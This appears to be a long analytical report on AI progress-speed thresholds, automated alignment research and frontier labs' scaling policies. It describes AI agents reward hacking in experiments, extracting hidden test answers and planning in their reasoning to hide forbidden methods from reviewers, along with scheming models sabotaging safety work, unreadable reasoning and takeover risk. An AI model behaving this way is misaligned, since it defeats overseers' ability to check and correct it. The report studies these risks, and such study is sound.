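So far, fast progress has been harmless when safeguards are far enough ahead, but this is less clear if one country or company suddenly gains a large lead. An AI system that perfectly obeys its owners can help them seize power, and good security keeps anyone else from using it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI systems acting alone, because taking over is easier with help from people who already have some power. If such people succeed, they will also control any more capable AI that comes later, so nobody else can use it to undo the damage.

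When progress is faster, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Amodei thinks that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If progress ran at four times its ordinary pace, a nine-month lag would equal three years of ordinary progress. The same calculation applies within a country. Fist and Khan note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. At that pace, a three-month delay would put the public a year of ordinary progress behind the companies.

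Rivals may act before they know whether a lead in AI is decisive. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. They propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Better alignment or security would not reassure a rival that fears the American government more than it fears American models.

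The pace alone doesn't determine how large a lead one country or company will gain. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare acceleration that comes only from AI software with acceleration that also involves chips and the industry behind them. Both could be extremely fast, but software-only acceleration would probably concentrate power in one country or company, because the whole feedback loop can run inside existing datacenters. The broader kind would involve many countries and industries.

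Slowing down can also worsen the balance of power. Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint are that enforcing it may put control over AI in very few hands, and that careful countries may lose ground to authoritarian ones. But he doesn't think rivals are bound to race. In one of his examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is waiting. Each country does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint can last if both believe in it, but it fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

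If everything sped up equally, rivals would catch up faster too, and diplomats would have time to react. The danger therefore depends on speed relative to competitors and to the institutions that restrain the powerful. A relative-speed threshold will miss this danger if the company measures only its own alignment and security. An absolute-speed threshold does a little better, since the same delay leaves rivals further behind when progress is faster. But it would fail to trigger if a developer kept its old pace while its competitors stalled.

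Speed also matters because one of the best remedies is only available early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While the outcome is uncertain, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has developed superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. If AI improves twice as fast, negotiators may have half as long to reach a deal.

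### Whether speed is easier to observe

Speed might also be a better trigger because it seems easier to measure than readiness, but it has proved difficult to measure too. Fist and Khan report that in August 2026 Anthropic's documentation suggested its recent Mythos models had set a faster trend, while an independent index by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

A model's ability depends partly on how much computing power it may use on a task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter from November 2026, James Tillman argues that some recent models keep improving when they get far more computing power per task than they had in training. An attacker or a research team could use 1,000 times as much computing power on one important problem as a tester uses on each question. Tests with a fixed budget might then show steady progress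 while models' maximum ability rises much faster. Such tests could therefore understate the speed of progress and, by missing dangerous abilities, the safeguards required.

Measuring readiness is still harder, because it includes measuring capability. Some errors also matter less when measuring speed. If a test underrates every model by 10 points, the difference between last year's model and this year's is still correct, but a comparison of either model's capability with its safeguards is off by 10 points.

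Speed is easier to measure than safety readiness, which is a good reason to use it as an alarm, but this doesn't show that speed itself makes AI dangerous. When the alarm goes off, people still have to find out whether there is a danger.

### What an absolute line could rest on

None of these arguments shows that speed would be dangerous if everything else kept up. The calendar-time argument reduces to the relative view, as does the short-warning argument when people know what to prepare for. Both can still justify an absolute-speed threshold if its multiple is based on a safeguard whose own speed is nearly fixed. The security upgrade would set the threshold at a multiple of 1.33. A law that takes just as long however good AI becomes would set it at 1, unless legislators had started early.

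There are two reasons to watch speed even when a developer's own safeguards look sufficient. First, the developer may have misjudged what safeguards its models require, and fast progress gives it less time to find out, so the safety margin should widen as progress accelerates. Second, the developer's lead may threaten others however safe its models are, so we also need to measure how far the leading developer is ahead of everyone else. A threshold set at two or five times the past rate of progress doesn't provide that margin or measurement, though it may prompt people to look for them.

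## Whether faster safety research should move the line, 2023 to 2026

AI that can help make models more capable can also help make them safe. If it speeds up both kinds of research, a developer might argue that its danger line should move, because capabilities improving twice as fast are less worrying if safeguards improve three times as fast. Fortune (2026) reports a bolder hope that self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment. In 2023, OpenAI built a research plan around automated alignment work, and by 2026 several experiments had tested parts of that approach.

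### An automated alignment researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve alignment for AI systems much smarter than people. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the plan, the team wanted to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

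In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith explains why automating alignment research might be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Aligning a human-level AI researcher should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and once people had one such researcher, they could run many fast copies of it. They wouldn't have to hand everything over to the copies, because they could keep checking the work and step in when they found a problem.

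OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew, since a fifth of the 2023 total is only 2% of a total ten times as large. This shows that a company can announce such a plan and then not provide the computing power for it. It doesn't show that AI can't do alignment research, because the models of 2023 were nowhere near able to try.

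### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already handle safely to expand the range of systems they could build or deploy safely, then use the better AI they can now safely access to expand that range again. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

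Alignment research is only part of the safety loop. AI could also find and repair weaknesses in software, watch for AI systems operating without permission, forecast risks, and help rival countries verify that each is complying with an agreement. Some of the slower parts of safety readiness, such as governance, might therefore speed up too.

But Carlsmith argues for using AI for safety work, not for letting capabilities advance faster. If AI accelerates capability research while safety work still depends on a small number of people, he expects developers to lose control quickly unless they hold capabilities back. He wants restraint even if automated alignment research succeeds.

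He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. A developer would want to stay there as long as possible. If it raised its speed threshold because safety research had accelerated, it would pass through the sweet spot faster, just when its models had become most useful for safety. But staying there means the safety loop has to work with the models that already exist. And there may be no sweet spot, if AI becomes able to overpower people before it becomes much help with safety.

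OpenAI returned to its plan in September 2026, with more caution. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) put building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" first among the company's priorities. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that without help from more powerful AI, people are unlikely to develop a good theory of how models generalise any time soon. He also warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, and that no laboratory is ready to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

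OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and points out that this system could also do safety research. But a system that can do alignment research can generally do capability research too, so building one speeds up whichever kind of work the company assigns to it.

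### Three times and twice

Suppose a developer's models need 100 points of protection and have 85, a gap of 15. Capability progress at the baseline rate raises the protection needed by 10 points a year, and the developer's safeguards also improve by 10 points a year. AI then speeds up both capability research and safety research.

| Speed-up | Safeguards needed after a year | Safeguards in place after a year | Gap |
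|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| Safety 3×, capability 2× | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| Safety 2×, capability 3× | 130 | 105 | 25 |

When safety gets the larger speed-up, the gap closes after 18 months. By then the developer has made as much capability progress as it would in three years at the baseline rate, with too little protection the whole time. If it paused capability progress and continued the faster safety research, the gap would close in six months. When capability gets the larger speed-up, the gap grows by 10 points a year and will shrink only if the developer slows capability progress to below twice the baseline rate.

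Both cases reach Anthropic's multiple of two but fall short of OpenAI's multiple of five. An absolute-speed threshold doesn't distinguish a closing gap from a growing one, so the case for giving some credit to faster safety research is reasonable.

But comparing the two speed-ups isn't enough. Suppose the developer's safeguards had been improving by only 5 points a year before AI helped. Tripling that gives 15 points a year, while doubled capability progress requires 20. The gap now grows by 5 points a year, even though safety research has sped up more than capability research. If a is the speed-up of safety work, b the speed-up of capability work, and s₀ the rate at which safeguards improved before, the gap narrows only if

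a × s₀ > b × R′(C) × r₀

As before, r₀ is the baseline rate of capability progress and R′(C) is the extra protection each point of capability requires. A company that reports only the first speed-up, or both, still omits the two starting rates. The value of a must also reflect safeguards in use, not just the research behind them.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The early experiments automated parts of alignment research. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to invent scenarios and test whether another behaves badly in them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs such faults with little human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and vulnerability to one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions), and it did better than methods that don't adapt as they go.

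Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave AI agents an open research problem. People will eventually have to supervise models smarter than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The teacher makes mistakes, so the question is how much of its true ability the student can still show. The measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

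where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The heaviest tenth of agent users in OpenAI's research organisation each use more than $7,000 of computing a day at public prices, so one of them could spend $18,000 in three days. The comparison between researchers and agents wasn't equal, because the agents were free to invent new methods and had far more working time. Still, the agents made real progress on a problem that earlier methods had handled badly.

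The results transferred less well. The agents had worked on judging which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another leading method worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements.

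The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. They could also extract hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some tricks passed tests on unfamiliar data because that data contained the same patterns.

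In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a broader set of problems, with better defences against cheating, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip. Another AI model checked the code beforehand, and the agents never saw the test questions.

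The leading methods reduced all ten failings on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers cost about $150 an hour.

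Anthropic's headline comparison makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run. Anthropic says the best automated method was 20% better than the best human one. The people also had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

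The fixes may also have made the models less capable. Anthropic's summary says that they didn't degrade capabilities, but the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A developer might well decide not to use a fix that weakened a commercial model this much, in which case the fix would add nothing to the safeguards in place.

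The most relevant test for automated research had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, against 72% for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising scores from Petri, which also produced the final result, so the test lacked the independent check that Petri had provided in the experiments on small models.

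No one tested whether the improvements survive further training, either. That matters because, as Pachocki explains, a model that seems well aligned can learn to bend its principles when developers train it hard on very difficult goals. Another version of the August paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better. The agents are good at reducing faults that people have already described and can measure.

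### Work that is hard to score

A computer could score every one of these tasks, and such tasks make up much more of capability research than of safety research. Carlsmith distinguishes work where the goal is to raise a number, ordinary science where experiments can test a claim, and conceptual work where people mostly have to judge an argument by thinking it through. Capability research includes a lot of the first kind. Much alignment research is ordinary science, but some is conceptual, such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about much smarter ones.

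For this reason, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecast rests on about a week of thought and a very uncertain model, so the tenfold figure deserves little weight. Pachocki supports the reasoning more directly by saying that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others.

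The difference probably exists within safety research too. The researcher David Africa suggests in his notes that theoretical work will lag because it is hard to check whether someone has turned a messy problem into the right precise one. In experimental machine learning, trying many things can partly replace good intuition. But experiments also slow down when the faults are subtle. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only when agents work for days. If one trial took two days, each of their agents could have made only one attempt in its 48 hours, rather than about 30 attempts.

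Carlsmith's reply is to automate the experimental work first and use it to make the rest easier to check. For example, AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments to learn when a model that does well at checkable tasks can also be trusted with uncheckable ones. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that solving their own problem, finding a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models, would help with tasks that nobody can score. Carlsmith adds that companies have commercial reasons to solve these problems, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to judge. This is a good reason to expect safety research to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that it will speed up in time.

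In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute identify a more serious danger, which is that AI systems doing alignment research may produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if they aren't trying to sabotage anything. If the systems instead fail to find a way to align the next model and everyone knows it, the developer can stop.

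People make such mistakes too, but they are harder to catch in research done by AI. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems also make strange mistakes that people don't think to look for. And they can produce far more research than anyone has time to read, much of it from copies of one model that overlook the same errors.

Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A developer that treats such papers as independent will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty in each paper is honestly reported.

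In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover the error only by releasing a dangerous model. Faster research can therefore raise a developer's estimate of its safeguards without improving them, in which case a relative-speed threshold would not be triggered when it should be.

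Chen and colleagues respond that their kind of work is comparatively safe to automate because they test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but somebody still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck.

### When the researcher may be the problem

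A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, would have a reason to do safety research badly and capability research well. It could plant errors in the safety work or hold back its best ideas. Capabilities would then advance faster while safety only appeared to improve. Carlsmith also worries that any AI capable enough to help a great deal might be able to take over.

The deepest version of this objection is that the plan is circular, because it needs aligned AI to align AI. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about alignment, think people would first have to enhance human intelligence. The answer is that the early systems need only be trustworthy enough to do research under supervision, which should be easier to achieve than aligning a superintelligence that nobody can supervise. The plan depends on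 two factual questions: whether systems at that level will scheme, and whether people could detect it.

The evidence on detection so far is encouraging but fragile. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none became a reported result. In most of the 39, the agent repeated the same training in the hope of a luckier score. But several agents planned in their written reasoning to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. Because the agents wrote such plans down, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating. Pachocki, however, says that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at controlling what they write and partly because they can do more without writing anything.

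Errors can also build up from one model to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each model helps to show that its successor is safe. If each assessment independently has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. Faster progress means more assessments per year, so each needs to be more reliable to keep the yearly risk the same.

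### Paying for it in time

Capable and honest AI researchers still wouldn't help safety much if companies gave them other work. Carlsmith calls this one of the most serious problems and offers no clever solution. The $18,000 experiment suggests that small, well-defined projects needn't be expensive, but training and testing frontier models takes computing power that a company could use for its products. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power it used for Astra experiments fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. OpenAI concludes that spare computing power is naturally put to other uses. A company that wants to use it for safety will have to decide that in advance, and one proposal is to reserve a fixed share.

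Timing matters even if safety research eventually gets the larger speed-up. In the example where safety research triples in speed and capability research doubles, suppose the speed-up for safety starts six months after the one for capability. The gap grows from 15 points to 20 by then and takes two more years to close. The developer is short of protection for two and a half years instead of one and a half, and its models are more capable during the extra year.

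Some forecasters doubt that AI will speed up safety research enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower AI progress. The group doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even allowing for what it calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI to speed up safety research.

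Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, in large part because automated research could quickly produce systems far more capable than people, on which current safety methods probably wouldn't work. He accepts that AI could improve those methods in the meantime, but sees various ways this could fail. Even if Anthropic were three months ahead and used the lead to be careful, he would put the risk at perhaps 20%. He would expect much less risk from a lead of two or three years spent well on safety. These are personal judgements, but they show why someone can think automated safety research is essential and still want capabilities to advance slowly.

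### What would justify a higher threshold

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies separately track how far AI automates safety research and capability research, by testing models on both kinds of task and surveying staff or, with more effort, by running randomised trials of people working with and without AI. Evidence that safety researchers work faster is a start, but no company should move its line on that evidence alone, because it measures the pace of research and not the level of protection.

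The developer would also have to know how much of the improvement is real. In the earlier case, safeguards seem to improve by 30 points a year while the models' needs grow by 20. If a third of that improvement shows up only on the developer's tests, the true rate is 20 and the gap stays at 15 points, even though the developer's records show it closing within 18 months. So a fix should count only if it works on the models the developer uses, after the rest of their training, and on tests that the AI researchers did not optimise for.

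Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could help estimate the discount. One team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team misses a third of the planted errors, a developer has little reason to trust an assessment that leaves only a small margin. The exercise would still understate the problem if the agents' natural mistakes are harder to find than the planted ones.

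The speed-up also has to reach the weakest safeguard, and any existing gap has to close before the threshold moves.

If all this held, the threshold should rise only as far as safeguards can keep up. If a developer's safeguards just met its needs at the baseline pace and now improve three times as fast, its threshold could rise to at most three times the baseline. It would have to come down again if safety work slowed. No experiment has yet shown a lasting speed-up of safeguards on production models, so no developer could use the published results to justify raising the threshold.

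Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not raise their speed thresholds when safety research also gets faster. Faster safety research helps only after a company crosses the line, for example by shortening OpenAI's halt. This approach seems better, because a developer with excellent evidence that its safety research is keeping up loses little by having to present it, and a developer that has misjudged its safety research gets a warning it would otherwise miss.

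Pachocki would go further and let confidence in safety determine how fast companies may scale, with outside auditors or governments enforcing the standard. That would reward a developer for showing that its models are safe, regardless of how quickly it did so. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power used for AI research, at least for now. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about which models are too risky are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and a developer that asked for a higher threshold would be asking someone to make such a judgement.

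## One company's readiness or everyone's, 2025 and 2026

So far, S has stood for the safeguards of a single developer. But a dangerous model can harm people no matter who built it, so one developer's excellent safeguards don't keep protection worldwide from falling behind AI capabilities. A relative-speed threshold therefore has to specify whose safeguards count. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their obligations depend more openly on what their rivals do.

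### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

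Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object to the framework as a whole, on the grounds that, in the words of their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful rival. Suppose five developers have safeguards worth 80 points, and a sixth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 30. If all five had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the sixth. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would apply it only to its own change. An increase of half a percentage point in risk may look negligible to each company, but five of them add 2.5 percentage points.

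Google DeepMind holds that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if other developers adopt them widely. For example, if five companies have equally capable models and four guard the weights well, a thief will steal from the fifth. The industry's protection against theft is therefore about as good as that of its least secure company.

Anthropic already had a clause of this kind. In October 2024, it broadened its original exception for extreme emergencies. The May 2025 wording allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

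### The end of the pledge to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause training if the security its models needed was not ready in time. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor described the pledge as a promise to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research, which is close to a relative-speed threshold.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, where each party does what is sensible for itself but everyone ends up worse off. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

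The announcement also cited the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a line. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. This lag is itself an example of capabilities advancing faster than safety readiness.

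Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build. The highest security level for model weights on the research organisation RAND's scale, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considers it impossible at present without help from national security agencies.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, adds an argument about honesty. Under the old policy, he writes, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher lines could have forced the company to pause, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that models weren't capable enough to cross it or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

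Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Under the old policy, meeting it would have required security against state attackers, which Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build within two years without a pause or something similar. The announcement would have had much more serious consequences for the company under the old rules, though its duties to investors may also explain why it made the announcement.

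### Goals and reports in place of safety levels

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also stops using fixed safety levels to specify safeguards for future models, and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Karnofsky compares this to drug regulation, where a company can choose how to make its case but has to cover certain topics.

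This approach is more flexible, but it sets no fixed value for R(C), the protection that a given capability requires. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments. Until they do, each developer judges its own. Giving up fixed values loses less than it seems, however, because Anthropic had never clearly defined its higher levels.

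The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two main new kinds of document, is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, restrictions on use, and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Karnofsky argues that people accomplish more when their goals are achievable, just as he runs faster when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

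Anthropic's Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, come closer to measuring whether safeguards suffice. They cover public models and the riskier internal ones. In them, Anthropic estimates the danger that remains after safeguards, judges whether the benefits justify it, and describes where it falls short of its own recommendations to the industry. It doesn't have to close the gaps it reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

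### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what others already create. Anthropic may now use it to justify going ahead even when the industry's overall risk is high. If Anthropic does this, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report.

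The strength of the argument depends on the danger. Suppose five companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even if the five together create a large risk.

Loss of control is different because a company that withdraws removes almost all the risk it creates. If each of the five independently has a 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, and one company's withdrawal reduces it to about 3.9%. A rival's misaligned model doesn't make Anthropic's own any safer. Anthropic doesn't draw this distinction in its rules for marginal risk, although it does have to assess each threat separately in its reports.

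### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix to the policy. The appendix defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
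| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

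The table includes no promise to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it is probably the most dangerous one. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, because they require clear or strong evidence. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their internal models are. The promises may therefore rarely apply.

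Suppose every company adopted the same appendix. Each would have to match the others if they all had strong safeguards and could prove it, but no company would have to adopt such safeguards first. The promise to match better safeguards could spread cheap protections through the industry, but not expensive ones such as security against states. Karnofsky accepts that the appendix signals intentions more than it solves the coordination problem. He didn't want to promise a pause whenever evidence about competitors was missing, because that could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

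Anthropic's November announcement makes these promises more than hypothetical. If the models Anthropic had in mind are imminent, its duty to delay may depend mainly on how close its competitors are. Since April 2026, the policy has also explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, so the company can be more careful than its rivals but isn't required to be.

### What automated research would require

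The difference between promises and recommendations is clearest at the threshold for automated research. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists the two side by side, and the table below summarizes them.

| Danger | What the industry would need | What Anthropic promises unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and theft | A strong argument that even users and thieves with the backing of leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, probably with security at about RAND's SL4 | Ambitious security research, and internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays |
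| Insiders | Protection even against malicious staff with the greatest access, up to and including the chief executive | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour |
| Misaligned models | Very strong evidence of safety, with a careful check for manipulation by AI systems | Systematic alignment assessments, with tests of how well its own methods work |

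The recommendations call for safeguards at least as strong as the models require, or S ≥ R(C), while the promises are mostly to do work that should raise S. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

How much security a model needs also depends on other companies. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as potential thieves. A model therefore needs more security when its developer has reckless rivals, which is also when the developer will be most reluctant to slow down to build that security.

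### When a careful leader pauses

Anthropic's central argument is that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing. A simple example with invented figures shows what must be true for this to happen.

A careful leading company is about to build a dangerous model. The model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company builds it now, and a 1% chance if the company waits until its safeguards are ready. Less careful rivals will build similar models either way, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Treating these chances as independent gives the total risk.

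| Leader's choice | Leader's risk | Rivals' risk | Added risk from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1% | 10% | none | 10.9% |
| Goes ahead, with no effect on rivals | 4% | 10% | none | 13.6% |
| Goes ahead and makes rivals safer | 4% | 5% | none | 8.8% |
| Goes ahead and makes rivals safer, but may lose its weights to thieves | 4% | 5% | 3% | 11.5% |

Rivals' recklessness alone isn't a reason for the leader to go ahead. If the leader has no effect on the rivals' risk, its pause lowers the total risk from 13.6% to 10.9%. A pause raises the total only if staying in front would make the rivals safer, for instance because the leader shares its safety research or wins support for regulation. In this example, staying in front would have to reduce the rivals' risk by more than about 2.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

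Theft can reverse the answer again. In the last row, thieves have a 30% chance of stealing the leader's model, and the stolen, unprotected copy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. This adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is enough to make pausing the safer choice.

Even without theft, rivals can copy the leader by learning from published ideas or by training their own models on its models' answers (distillation). Suppose the leader is at 120 points on a capability scale, a rival is at 100, and models become dangerous at 140. Both advance by 20 points a year, but the rival manages only 10 when there is nobody ahead to copy. If the leader continues, it reaches 140 after one year and the rival after two. If the leader pauses at 120, the rival catches up after one year, then slows down and reaches 140 after three. The pause postpones the first dangerous model by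 two years. If the rival didn't depend on copying, it would reach 140 after two years whether or not the leader paused, so the pause would postpone the first dangerous model by only one year and give the rival the lead.

The case for continuing is therefore strongest when the leader's security is good, its rivals don't need its ideas, and its example or research makes them much safer. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of this effect on rivals' safety. A company that pauses can still do safety research on the models it already has, so it should lose much less influence in a short pause than in a long one.

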